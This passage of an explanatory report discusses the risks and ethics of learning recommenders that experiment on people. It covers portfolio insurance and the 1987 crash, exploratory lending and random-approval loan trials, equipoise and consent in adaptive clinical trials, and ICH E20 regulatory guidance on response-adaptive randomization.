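Investors have an advantage over most patients because they can divide their stake. After a year in the deposit, this investor could put about $19 of the next $1,000 into the new product and still be sure of meeting the floor. An investor can also set the floor on total wealth instead of earnings, which allows much larger experiments because the original capital counts towards the floor.

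### Portfolio insurance and October 1987

*Portfolio insurance* is a set of rules for keeping wealth above a floor by moving money between shares and safe assets. One common version sets the amount in shares as

$$\text{shares} = m \times (\text{wealth} - \text{floor}),$$

where $m$ is a fixed multiplier. If wealth is 100, the floor is 90 and the multiplier is 5, the investor puts 50 into shares and keeps 50 in safe assets. If shares fall by 10%, wealth drops to 95 and the rule allows only 25 in shares, so the investor sells 20 of the remaining 45.

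The floor holds only if the investor can sell in time. If shares fell by more than 20% before the next trade, the investor would lose more than 10 and wealth would drop below 90. In general, the rule fails if shares fall by more than $1/m$ between trades.

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%. The table shows how a fall or rise in share prices would change wealth of 100 with a floor of 90 if the investor could not trade during the change, ignoring interest on the safe assets.

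| Multiplier | Amount in shares | Largest fall without a breach | Wealth after a 22.6% fall | Wealth after a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 33% | 93.2 | 106 |
| 5 | 50 | 20% | 88.7 | 110 |
| 8 | 80 | 12.5% | 81.9 | 116 |

A lower multiplier would have kept the floor that day, but with smaller gains in good years. The rule can also lose money when the floor holds. If shares fall by 10% and then recover fully, the investor with a multiplier of 5 ends up with 97.8, having sold before the recovery. An investor who kept the original shares would be back at 100.

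Many large US investors were using portfolio insurance in 1987. They could trade during the day but could not sell as fast as their rules required, and their selling probably helped to push prices down further. A single client's trades may be too small to affect the market, but a million clients following the same algorithm could move it together. A firm that tests the algorithm on each account separately would miss this combined effect.

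The crash also shows why confidence bounds can fail in finance. The proof for Conservative UCB assumes that extreme results are no more common than under a bell curve. If daily share returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of 20% would happen less than once in $10^{80}$ days. Real returns have *heavy tails*, meaning extreme results are far more common than under a bell curve.

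Even a good estimate can go out of date when the market changes. In the calm market that Alsabah and colleagues model, shares return 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, a monthly loss of more than 5.5% would happen about once in 44 months. In their volatile market, where the return is 1.25% and the standard deviation is 5 points, it would happen about once in 11 months. An adviser that set its loss limit using only calm years would therefore exceed it about four times as often as planned in the volatile market.

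Financial losses also tend to affect many clients at once. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 5% chance of a serious loss. If the losses are independent, as with many drug reactions, about 50 people will have one, and almost never more than 75. If all 1,000 hold the same fund, there may be a 95% chance that nobody has a serious loss and a 5% chance that everyone does.

A cumulative floor gives little protection when all clients lose at once, because there are no good results to offset the losses. To keep its promise, a firm would have to assume that this could happen to everyone in the same fund. It would also learn slowly despite having many clients, because 1,000 clients who hold the same fund for a year provide only one year of evidence about its returns.

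### Loans that nobody made

Lending is closer to medicine than to share trading, because a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Reweighting old records can't supply that information.

Rejected applicants can be much riskier than accepted ones. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of normally accepted loans. The company usually accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample was typical, between 73% and 84% of the borrowers it would normally have refused fell that far behind.

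The company therefore had about 530 more bad loans than it would have had from 1,967 loans to its usual customers. In return, it could test its scoring model on the full range of applicants. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model appeared to let through about 1% bad loans when tested only on previously accepted applicants, but 21% when tested on a representative sample.

Suppose a lender explores by lending $1,000 at 15% interest to someone with a 30% chance of repaying nothing. Its expected profit is

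$$0.7 \times 150 - 0.3 \times 1{,}000 = -195.$$

The lender would break even if the chance of total loss were about 13%. It might still make the loan if it expected to find a group of reliable borrowers among the people it now refuses. Suppose one refused applicant in five belongs to a group with a default rate of only 5%. The lender would need about 60 loans to that group, with three defaults, to be 95% confident that the group's default rate was below 13%. If it lent to refused applicants at random, it would have to make about 300 loans to include those 60, at an expected cost of $58,500. Each later loan to the reliable group would earn $92.50 on average, so the lender would recover that cost after about 630 of them.

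A default can also harm the borrower. If collection fees and worse access to credit cost a defaulting borrower the equivalent of $500, each exploratory loan adds an expected harm of $150. Adding this to the lender's $195 would be misleading, because a borrower who defaults has had the use of the $1,000. The lender should weigh the benefits and harms to borrowers separately from its own profit, because an experiment that pays for itself can still leave some borrowers much worse off.

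*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates part of this harm. Each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 10, which rises by one point after repayment, falls by one after default and stays the same after a rejection. Among 100 borrowers with a 30% default rate, about 70 would gain a point and 30 would lose one, so the average score would rise even though the borrowers who defaulted would find it harder to get their next loan.

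Never exploring can also do harm. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proves, within its model, that a lender that approves only applicants above its current threshold can end up setting the threshold too high. This can exclude reliable borrowers from minority groups whose credit scores have historically been lower.

Lenders can get some of this information more cheaply. Kozodoi and colleagues tested a method that infers the likely outcomes of some rejected applications and adds them to the training data. Among the applicants that the scoring model would accept, it reduced the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. They describe such methods' potential as modest and consider better evaluation of scoring models more promising. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) found that data from a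 delivery app could predict the creditworthiness of people in Mexico without a credit history. A lender could use such data to choose its exploratory loans more carefully, though somebody still has to make loans before a model can learn who repays.

A lender can also start with a small loan. If it lends $100 instead of $1,000 on the same terms, its expected loss falls from $195 to $19.50. However, someone who repays $100 may not be able to repay $1,000, so the lender still takes a risk each time it raises the limit.

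### What happened when lenders approved people at random

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes how a South African lender charging 200% annual interest agreed to reconsider some applicants it had just rejected. Loan officers first separated marginal cases from clearly unsuitable ones. A computer then picked marginal cases at random for the officers to approve. The officers, whose pay gave them a reason to avoid bad loans, approved only 53% of them. The lender did not tell applicants that chance played a part in the decision.

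Six to twelve months later, applicants the computer had picked were more likely than the others to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry. They also had higher incomes, but more symptoms of stress and depression. The additional loans appeared profitable, though less so than the lender's usual ones. Credit records one to two years later showed no effect on applicants' credit scores, which is some evidence against a delayed debt trap.

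*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, less selective trial with a lender in Nigeria. The lender's phone app approved 4% of new applicants regardless of their credit score, unless it detected signs of fraud. The maximum first loan was between about $3 and $36, and customers who repaid could borrow more. Interest rates ranged from 195% to 287% a year.

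After about three months, automatic approval had raised a measure of well-being by 0.28 standard deviations among people whom the lender would otherwise have refused, mainly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. It had no significant effect on income or on their ability to cope with financial shocks. Offering larger first loans made no significant difference to well-being.

The follow-up was short, so these results may understate the risk to borrowers. By the time of the survey, borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received. Of the borrowers in the sample, 23% had defaulted at least once, which barred them from borrowing from the lender again. The analysis also covered only 1,618 of the 46,937 people in the trial. Björkegren and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in who took part, but people in serious difficulty may have been less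 willing to answer a survey about their loans.

A third experiment took place in Kenya with the digital lender Tala. According to the news site Zawya, Tala randomly approved 5,023 applicants it had first rejected, and researchers compared them with 4,352 who stayed rejected. In Devex's *Can a $40 loan change a life?*, the researchers report that the approved borrowers had 21% higher monthly incomes and were 23.5% more likely to be working.

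These trials suggest that cautious lenders turn away many people whom a small loan would help, but they do not show that exploratory loans are harmless to the minority who default. *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* (Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues) describes high default rates as a general problem in digital lending. A trial that reported defaulters' outcomes separately would be more useful for setting a per-decision floor, although it would also have to estimate how defaulters would have fared without the loan.

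Lenders can experiment with prices as well as approvals. Approving a loan as an experiment risks the lender's money, while testing a higher interest rate costs the borrower money. On a one-year loan of $1,000, testing 20% interest instead of 15% costs the borrower an extra $50 if they accept the loan and repay it. Karlan and Zinman mention an earlier experiment with the same South African lender's existing customers, whose demand for loans depended far more on the repayment period than on the price. If that is common, a learning recommender rewarded for profit could learn to raise prices without losing many customers.

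### Do bandit algorithms choose financial products for the public?

The trials in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya tested random approval, not bandit algorithms. Researchers have analysed the robo-advisers described above mathematically and simulated one of them, but have not tested any in a trial with real clients. There is therefore little public evidence on whether a bandit algorithm can choose investments or loans well for retail customers, or how often it would harm them.

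Financial firms may still be experimenting, as they have little reason to publish the results. The Nigerian lender frequently ran randomized tests as part of its normal business. A firm may see exploration as cheap. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection with a million borrowers in each run, choosing at random in 8% of decisions lowered the system's score by only about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. But the score could not measure how an unsuitable choice affected a real person in debt.

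The choice of reward may be a greater danger than the exploration. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a live bandit algorithm that chose which push message to send to users. Its reward was a same-day signal, and users who showed the signal were more likely to do what the company wanted later. But messages that produced more of the signal tended to produce less of that later behaviour, with a correlation of about −0.8, so the algorithm favoured the messages that worked worst. Measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation positive.

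The outcome of an investment could take decades to appear, instead of days. A recommender can record within minutes whether a client buys a pension product, but not whether the product will provide a good income in retirement. If the recommender is rewarded for sales, it will learn which products people can be persuaded to buy, and a floor on that reward will protect the firm's revenue but not the client's savings.

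## When is it acceptable to experiment on patients or customers, and must they agree?

A South African lender approved some rejected applicants at random without telling them that chance had played a part. Doctors who chose between two drugs at random would normally need their patients' agreement. They would also need to show that neither drug was already known to be worse. The usual test for this is *equipoise*, real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better.

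### Whose uncertainty counts

The legal scholar Charles Fried proposed the idea in 1974 to reconcile a researcher's duty to learn with a doctor's duty to the patient. A doctor who doesn't know which treatment is better does not knowingly disadvantage the patient by choosing at random.

London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, explains why uncertainty in one doctor's mind is the wrong test of whether a trial is acceptable. Many doctors were once convinced that high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants was better than standard chemotherapy for end-stage breast cancer, while others thought it more likely to do harm. If every doctor had a firm view, Fried's test would forbid the trial that could show who was right. And a doctor who started out undecided would favour one treatment after the first few results, so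 the trial would have to stop before it had convinced anyone else.

In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed *clinical equipoise*, which requires honest disagreement among experts. Another version of equipoise instead requires each expert to be undecided. Most ethicists' arguments about adaptive trials start from one of the two.

Suppose early results in a trial favour drug A over drug B, and the researchers raise each new patient's chance of getting A from 50% to 70%. Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher, objects that the trial no longer has equipoise (uncertainty about which drug is better). The researchers changed the chances because A looked better, yet they still give B to 30% of new patients. If it would be wrong to prescribe B outright, it seems equally wrong to give someone a 30% chance of getting it.

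### Can a losing treatment still be acceptable?

London answers that prescribing B outright may not be wrong. Suppose 100 specialists treat the disease, and 50 prefer A while 50 prefer B. After the early results, 20 of those who preferred B switch to A. The other 30 know the evidence and still recommend B, so a patient who saw one of them would get B as ordinary care. A trial may therefore assign a patient to B with any probability, as long as some informed group of experts would recommend B for that patient.

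On this view, the odds represent a patient's chance of meeting a doctor who favours each drug, and they change as doctors change their minds. If the trial stopped at the first sign of a difference, the 30 specialists would still prescribe B to their patients, and nobody would learn from the results.

Even if the specialists' averaged opinions now favour A, London argues that an average can change in ways that no expert's opinion would. Suppose one doctor thinks there is a 90% chance that A is better and a 90% chance of rain in Beijing, while another puts both at 10%. Both regard the two questions as unrelated. Averaging their opinions gives a 50% chance of each. But the averaged chance that A is better *and* it is raining is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so news of rain in Beijing would raise the averaged confidence in A to 82%.

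London's rule can help decide which options a learning recommender may try. It has to be applied to each patient separately, because a drug that experts would recommend for most people may be unacceptable for someone with kidney disease. Under the rule, a trial with a fixed minimum probability should drop B once no reasonable expert still recommends it.

The rule gives much less guidance on what the odds should be. Thompson sampling can reach 98% confidence in a treatment after four patients, when hardly any specialists would have changed their practice. London admits that someone must also decide when a shrinking minority of experts no longer counts as reasonable, and notes that such minorities sometimes turn out to be right.

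The trial also differs from ordinary care because its patients have given up the choice of looking for a doctor who prescribes the drug they want. Expert disagreement can justify prescribing either drug without justifying a random choice between them for a patient who has not agreed.

### What shifting the odds does for a patient

*Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) accepts that giving patients unequal odds of being assigned each treatment can be compatible with clinical equipoise. Sim doubts the common claim that changing those odds as results come in puts the individual patient first. He asks why evidence good enough to change the odds for patients' benefit isn't good enough to give everyone the treatment it favors.

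Suppose there is a 70% chance that A is better. Equal odds give the next patient a 50% chance of getting the better drug. If the odds of getting A rise to 70%, the patient's chance becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

Simply prescribing A would make it 70%. The adaptive trial therefore gives this patient 8 of the 20 percentage points available and gives up the other 12 to learn. Sim concludes that such trials are justified mainly by the total benefit to a group, which is a respectable aim but different from doing the best for each person.

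He considers fixed odds a more consistent response, since researchers assess the results only at planned checks and can then stop the whole trial. This argument is less convincing, because under equal odds a patient has a 50% chance of getting the better drug whether or not anyone has looked at the data. Not looking keeps the researchers from knowing that a patient is probably worse off, but it doesn't help the patient.

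Sim's other questions are harder to answer. Patients already taking B could ask to switch when the odds shift away from it, but switching them would ruin the comparison. Patients who join late may get B when the evidence against it is strongest, while those who join early get little benefit from adaptation. In theory, people could wait to join until the odds improve, but only if others join before them, and the sickest patients cannot wait.

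So in both kinds of trial, researchers ask some patients to accept a worse expected outcome to help others learn. London thinks researchers should ask for no more of this altruism than necessary. Even when the sacrifice is necessary, they need the patient's consent.

### When ordinary service becomes research

Research ethics distinguishes practice, which aims to help the person being treated, from research, which aims to produce knowledge that others can use. The Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of principles, makes this distinction and recommends ethical review for any activity that contains an element of research.

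The line was already hard to draw before learning recommenders. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, note that US institutions often call a project such as comparing two ways of reminding doctors about hygiene "quality improvement", which can exempt it from federal research rules, including those on review and consent.

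A recommender that never stops learning does research and provides a service at the same time. Each choice serves a patient or customer, and the outcome changes what the next one is offered, so there is no point at which research ends and service begins. Treating everything as service would remove research protections from people who are given an option mainly because its effects are uncertain, while treating everything as research would require consent forms even for choices that any good doctor would have made anyway.

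A choice can count as exploratory if the system would have chosen differently if it could not learn from the result. In the clinic with 14 patients, UCB with its original setting picked the newer drug only because of the bonus for uncertainty, so the choice was exploratory and the patient should have the protections of a research participant. If UCB had picked standard care, the choice would have been ordinary service, even though the clinic also learned from it.

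Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, call the use of such systems *autonomous experimentation*. In a conventional trial, people decide what to compare and when to stop, and an ethics board can read the plan. An autonomous system makes many of those decisions itself, continually and for very large numbers of people. Bird and colleagues worried about its spread into services that whole populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare, and warned that some common safeguards might not protect well against its risks.

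They apply three principles from research ethics to users: protecting their autonomy, minimizing their risk and distributing risk fairly. Floors and safe sets help minimize risk, but they include no step for getting users' permission, and a cumulative floor does not ensure that users share the risk fairly.

### Is it better to impose a policy untested?

Refusing to experiment can also harm patients. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year and two untested ways to remind doctors about hygiene. One would lead to infections in 2% of patients and the other in 3%, but nobody knows which is which. If the director picks one for everyone, there will be either 200 or 300 infections a year for as long as the policy lasts. If she gives each to half the patients, there will be about 250 in the first year, the same as the average from guessing. She can then use the better method for everyone and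 expect 200 a year.

Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which the education company Pearson randomly assigned students at different schools to see encouraging messages in its software or no messages. Critics condemned the experiment. Students without the messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and shown the messages to everyone, probably nobody would have complained, and all the students would have had the inferior version.

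When an organisation imposes a policy on all its patients or students, they have no more say than when it tests the policy on half of them. In slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) therefore argues that health systems and other organisations with captive audiences often have a duty to experiment.

The argument is strong when both policies are acceptable and nobody has good reason to prefer either. It gives much less support to a learning recommender that tries an option its own estimates rate as worse than the alternative. It also does not prove that consent is unnecessary. If people agreed to neither the test nor the blanket policy, perhaps both should have required their agreement. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before an organisation imposes an untested policy.

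### Do people object to experiments?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, including online volunteers and healthcare workers. Each participant read about someone who introduced policy A, introduced policy B, or ran a randomized test of the two, then rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on badges scored 3.93 on average and putting it on posters scored 4.35, but testing one against the other scored 2.74.

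The table shows the percentage who objected in seven non-clinical scenarios. The last column adds the objections to the two policies together.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Test of A against B | A and B added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
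| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

The last column addresses a criticism in *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) that people may object to a test only because they object to one of the policies in it. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to a test that gives people one or the other at random, even if none of them dislikes experiments. In the table, objections to the test exceed the sum of the other two only for poverty relief, by a fraction of a point. Dietvorst and colleagues also estimated how each person would have rated the worse of the two policies in these scenarios. The average was 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the test.

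They also objected that, in the medical scenarios, only people who read about the test learned that the director was withholding one of two possibly life-saving reminders from each patient, or that the doctor was unsure which drug to prescribe.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) answered the first criticism by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the test lower on average than whichever policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. While 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three decisions, 37% ranked it as the best. In a scenario about blood-pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic, where patients already got whichever drug the available doctor preferred, 59% ranked the test best.

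Doctors and nurses can also be averse to experiments. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the trial below both of the options it compared, while 6% to 35% rated it above both. The researchers found no significant aversion to trials of COVID-19 drugs or vaccines. This fits one explanation from the earlier research, that people dislike a test when they think experts should already know the answer, since few people would expect that with a new virus.

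In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar and two colleagues (2023) dispute that experiment aversion is general. They repeated one of the original studies and ran six more with altered scenarios. According to Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, the aversion appeared again in the exact repeat, but only on some measures in the altered versions. Bas and colleagues point out that the altered studies changed many things at once, so it's impossible to tell which change mattered.

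The aversion therefore seems real in some situations, but it varies with how they are described. All these scenarios involved a simple comparison of two policies, usually with a promise to adopt the better one. We can learn little from them about how people would judge a system that never stops experimenting and keeps changing the odds of receiving each option.

### Testing on customers without asking

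Facebook once changed the feeds of randomly chosen users to see whether other people's emotions would affect their own. Users who saw more negative posts wrote slightly more negative posts themselves, according to Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, and the study caused a public outcry.

Critics object that customers have not agreed to such tests and usually cannot find out about them. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* adds that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine adopted after its scandals. It also cites trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people may have no practical way to refuse.

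Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the notorious company experiments involved practices that would be objectionable even outside an experiment. The dating site OkCupid, for example, lied to users about how well they matched. A company can avoid this problem by testing only practices that would be acceptable to use on everyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that most tests compare wordings or layouts, so the risk is usually minimal. For sensitive topics, it suggests asking for consent or, where advance notice would spoil the test, explaining it afterwards.

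These replies work for page layouts but are weaker for a learning recommender, which may try options that nobody has reviewed. A company can check two headlines before a test, but a system that chooses among thousands of combinations of product, price and message may select an objectionable one and keep using it because it is profitable.

### What could a person agree to?

Sim argues that if changing results justify changing the odds of receiving each treatment, they are also important enough to tell participants about. The clinic would then have to update its consent information constantly, including for people who joined earlier. This could damage the trial, because patients who learned they were on the losing drug might leave, or feel discouraged and do worse.

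People may also agree to an experiment without understanding how it assigns treatments. Sim cites a study in which some people read about an adaptive trial and others read about one with fixed odds. Both groups felt they understood their trial equally well, but the adaptive group was less likely to identify correctly how treatments were assigned. Sim also warns about the *therapeutic misconception*, the belief that a trial picks each treatment to suit the individual. A learning recommender makes this worse, because "recommended for you" normally means that somebody thinks the option is the best choice. Those words are misleading if the system picked the option mainly to learn about it.

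People can meaningfully agree to fixed limits on what a system may do, but not to odds that change from day to day. A clinic could tell patients which treatments are possible, that each has a 20% to 80% chance of being chosen, and that they will be offered only treatments a specialist would be willing to prescribe for them. It could also state the largest expected loss the system allows. A per-decision floor is useful here because, unlike a cumulative floor, it can be promised to one person.

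The doctor could then tell each patient how likely the chosen treatment is to be the better one, even though Thompson sampling does not label individual choices as exploratory. After the 14 patients, a doctor could say, "The computer has picked the newer drug. On present evidence, there is a 35% chance that it's the better one. You can have standard care instead."

Consent and exploration conflict because many patients would choose standard care. *Exploration and Incentivized Participation in Randomized Trials* (Li and Slivkins, 2022) describes a trial meant to explore as evenly as possible, while each patient wants the option that looks best and might not join otherwise. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to take part when the description said that experts did not know which treatment was better.

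*Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found generally high public acceptance of asking for consent after the random choice, though people were less comfortable with the idea in more emotional situations. Its scenarios involved a common food supplement, so support might be lower for a cancer drug. A clinic that needs to hide the current odds could instead ask patients in advance whether they agree not to be told them, and have an independent committee monitor the results on their behalf.

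### A patient, a client and a customer

Patients depend on a doctor's judgement and may suffer permanent harm, so a system should experiment with an option only if some informed expert would recommend it for that patient and the patient has agreed that the choice may be partly random. Agreeing once at the start is enough for reminders to brush one's teeth, but a patient should be able to refuse a drug each time it is offered.

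A financial adviser who owes a client loyalty has less excuse to experiment, because the adviser can learn much of what they need from published prices and by asking the client. If two funds are equally suitable, choosing between them at random does the client no expected harm. But an adviser who puts a client into a fund that looks worse, to learn something useful for other clients or the firm, is no longer acting for that client. The client's signed consent does not fully solve this, because the client relies on the same adviser for advice on whether to sign.

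Ordinary customers expect a shop or film service to be honest with them, but not to put their interests first. General notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough when the worst result is a dull film. However, the type of relationship does not reliably indicate how much harm an experiment could do. A borrower is often an ordinary customer in this sense, and a bad loan can do more damage than many medical treatments.

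Price tests are especially hard to defend by analogy with medicine. A lender that tests 20% interest against 15% may not know which rate earns more, but no expert advising the borrower would recommend 20%, so there is no equipoise. The borrower can refuse the loan, but if they accept it without knowing about the 15% offer, they don't know what they are agreeing to.

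## What do medical regulators require before a system may learn from patients' outcomes?

A hospital may still need official permission before a learning recommender chooses patients' drugs, even if every patient consents. There are two main routes. The system can learn inside a research study whose plan regulators and an ethics committee have reviewed, or a company can sell it as a medical product after agreeing with the regulator how the system may change. Exploration fits more easily into a study, where patients know that the treatment's value is uncertain, because a company is supposed to show that a product works before patients get it.

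### Changing the odds in a trial that must prove a drug works

The most detailed guidance on the study route is a draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines through ICH, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then adopt them. In the United States the guidelines are recommendations, so a company can take another approach that meets the legal requirements.

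The draft mainly covers *confirmatory* trials, which are late-stage trials meant to show that a drug works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. It defines an adaptive design as one that lets a trial change in response to its interim results, in ways planned before the trial began. A learning recommender can meet this definition if the protocol sets out its learning rule, but not if the team rewrites the algorithm mid-trial because it is performing badly.

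Section 4.5 covers response-adaptive randomization. ICH acknowledges that some people value the method because fewer participants may get an inferior treatment, and it does not rule the method out, even for confirmatory trials. Its main concern is time trends. If patients' prospects improve during a trial while their odds of being assigned to a drug rise, the drug can look better than it is.

It also warns that an algorithm that assigns patients by efficacy alone may leave too few patients on a treatment that works slightly less well but is safer. Suppose drug A cures 62% of patients and seriously harms 8%, while drug B cures 58% and harms 1%. An algorithm rewarded only for cures would tend to move patients to A. If only 30 patients got B and none had a serious reaction, B's true risk could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, above A's 8%, so the trial could not show that B was safer.

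The table shows what section 4.5 requires of a proposal and what this would probably mean for a trial using Thompson sampling. The *sponsor* is the company or institution responsible for the trial.

| What ICH asks for | What a Thompson sampling trial would need |
|---|---|
| A procedure that is fixed and justified in advance | Written starting assumptions, dates for updating the odds, and limits on the odds |
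| Control of false positives, and reliable estimates | An analysis that allows for the changing odds |
| A plan for time trends | A few updates with a separate analysis of each stage, or a re-randomization test |
| Changes to the odds without the sponsor's involvement | Independent statisticians to run the algorithm |
| Little information given away by the new odds | Current odds hidden from doctors and the company |

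Researchers must also get accurate results to the algorithm in time and connect the algorithm to the system that assigns patients to treatments. ICH notes that adaptive designs may not suit trials that enrol patients quickly relative to the time results take. An example is the clinic described earlier, which treated 130 patients before seeing its first outcome.

Section 4.5 adds to the general rules for all adaptive trials. Under those rules, a proposal needs a "clear and compelling justification", including a comparison with other designs, some of them non-adaptive. Researchers should also generally limit the number and complexity of adaptations. A system that changes the odds of assigning each treatment after every patient would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

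### How a few updates can protect the result

One remedy for time trends that ICH accepts is to change the odds only once or a few times, then combine the stages using weights fixed in advance. With two stages, a common version is

$$Z = w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the differences between the treatments in each stage, divided by their standard errors. Each stage compares patients who joined in the same period and faced the same odds. Because the weights are fixed, the results of the first stage cannot affect how much the second one counts.

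In the earlier example, treatments A and B were equally good, but B looked better, partly because most of the healthier, later patients received it. Pooling all 200 patients gives a $Z$ of 1.51, so a difference at least this favourable to B would seem to have only a 6.5% probability if the treatments were equal. Combining the stages with equal weights gives a $Z$ of 0.62 and a probability of 27%, which is much less likely to mislead.

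This protection reduces precision somewhat, because the fixed weights count both stages equally. The second stage was less informative than the first, since it had only 20 patients on A and 80 on B. The method also stops working if the algorithm updates after every patient, because each stage would then contain one person and nobody to compare them with.

The other remedy is a re-randomization test, which ICH warns may give the trial less power than fixed odds would. The test allows frequent updates but requires knowing exactly how the trial assigned each patient. That requirement could conflict with another recommendation, that researchers should usually be able to depart from a planned adaptation without invalidating the result. In one of ICH's examples, a trial plans to pick the more effective of two doses, but interim results show similar benefits and an unexpected safety problem with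 the higher dose. A committee should be free to choose the lower dose. If a committee overruled a learning recommender in this way, statisticians rerunning the assignments would have to guess what the committee would have done with different results.

Such decisions fall to an independent data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review results during the trial. ICH strongly recommends that only this committee and a separate statistical team see interim results broken down by treatment. This would be a big change for a technology company whose engineers normally watch their algorithm's results every day. The engineers could still monitor whether the software was running, as the Oralytics team did, but another group would have to track which treatment was working better.

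### Assignments that doctors can predict

ICH discourages adaptive rules that assign treatments without any randomness. Its example is a trial of two treatments in which the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. A doctor who knows the last outcome also knows what the next patient will get. If the doctor trusts that treatment less, they might hold back a frail patient until the assignment changes, and the other treatment would then get sicker patients.

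The Michigan ECMO trial used a randomized version of this rule, so the same objection would not apply to it, but it probably would apply to UCB and greedy algorithms. Thompson sampling avoids the objection as long as its assignment probabilities stay well away from 0% and 100%.

The MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge points out in its comments on the draft that ordinary trials have a milder form of this weakness. Many assign patients in *permuted blocks*, such as groups of four in which two patients get treatment A and two get treatment B, in random order. If the first two patients get A, the next two must get B. A doctor who knew the block size and saw each treatment could predict a third of the assignments with certainty. Less predictable methods can keep the treatment groups nearly as balanced, and the unit wants the guideline to recommend them.

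### Should adaptive trials need a better excuse?

More broadly, the statisticians object that the draft gives too little weight to trial participants. They propose that the justification for an adaptive design include "clinical, statistical and patient-welfare considerations"; the draft requires only the first two. They also want sponsors to report measures such as how many participants are likely to get an inferior treatment.

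They exaggerate when they say the word "participant" hardly appears in the draft. Section 4.5 alone uses it repeatedly and mentions fewer treatment failures as an advantage. But their proposed change would fill a gap. ICH's examples of what sponsors should compare between designs are statistical power, expected sample size and the reliability of decisions, and none of these measures how many people would be worse off for taking part.

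The MRC Biostatistics Unit also wants fixed designs to face the same scrutiny. It says researchers who are very unsure about a treatment before the trial should have to explain why they chose not to adapt. Drug companies and European industry groups similarly complained that adaptive designs seem to take more effort to justify than fixed ones, though they praised the guideline overall (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

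Some of the extra work is justified because adaptation can introduce errors that a fixed design avoids. ICH notes that changing the sample size based on interim results can more than double the chance of a false positive if the analysis ignores the change. But this risk only justifies more statistical checks. It is not a reason to make a sponsor defend moving patients off a failing treatment but not keeping them on it.

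A randomization working group, whose comments the unit also published, calls section 4.5 "unduly conservative". The group objects that the draft treats time trends as a particular problem for trials that change the odds of assignment, when many of these trials can keep the control group's share constant and adapt only among the new treatments. Keeping that share constant leaves the control group large enough for a precise comparison, as Viele's example showed, but it does not remove the bias from time trends.

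Suppose a trial has two halves of 100 patients each, and the chance of recovery is 30% in the first half and 50% in the second, whichever treatment patients get. The control group gets 20 patients in each half, while one new drug gets 20 and then 60. On average, 16 of the 40 control patients recover (40%), compared with 36 of the 80 on the drug (45%). The drug looks better only because a larger share of its patients joined in the second half. The working group's advice to analyse each period separately would solve this, and ICH could add that advice without weakening its warning.

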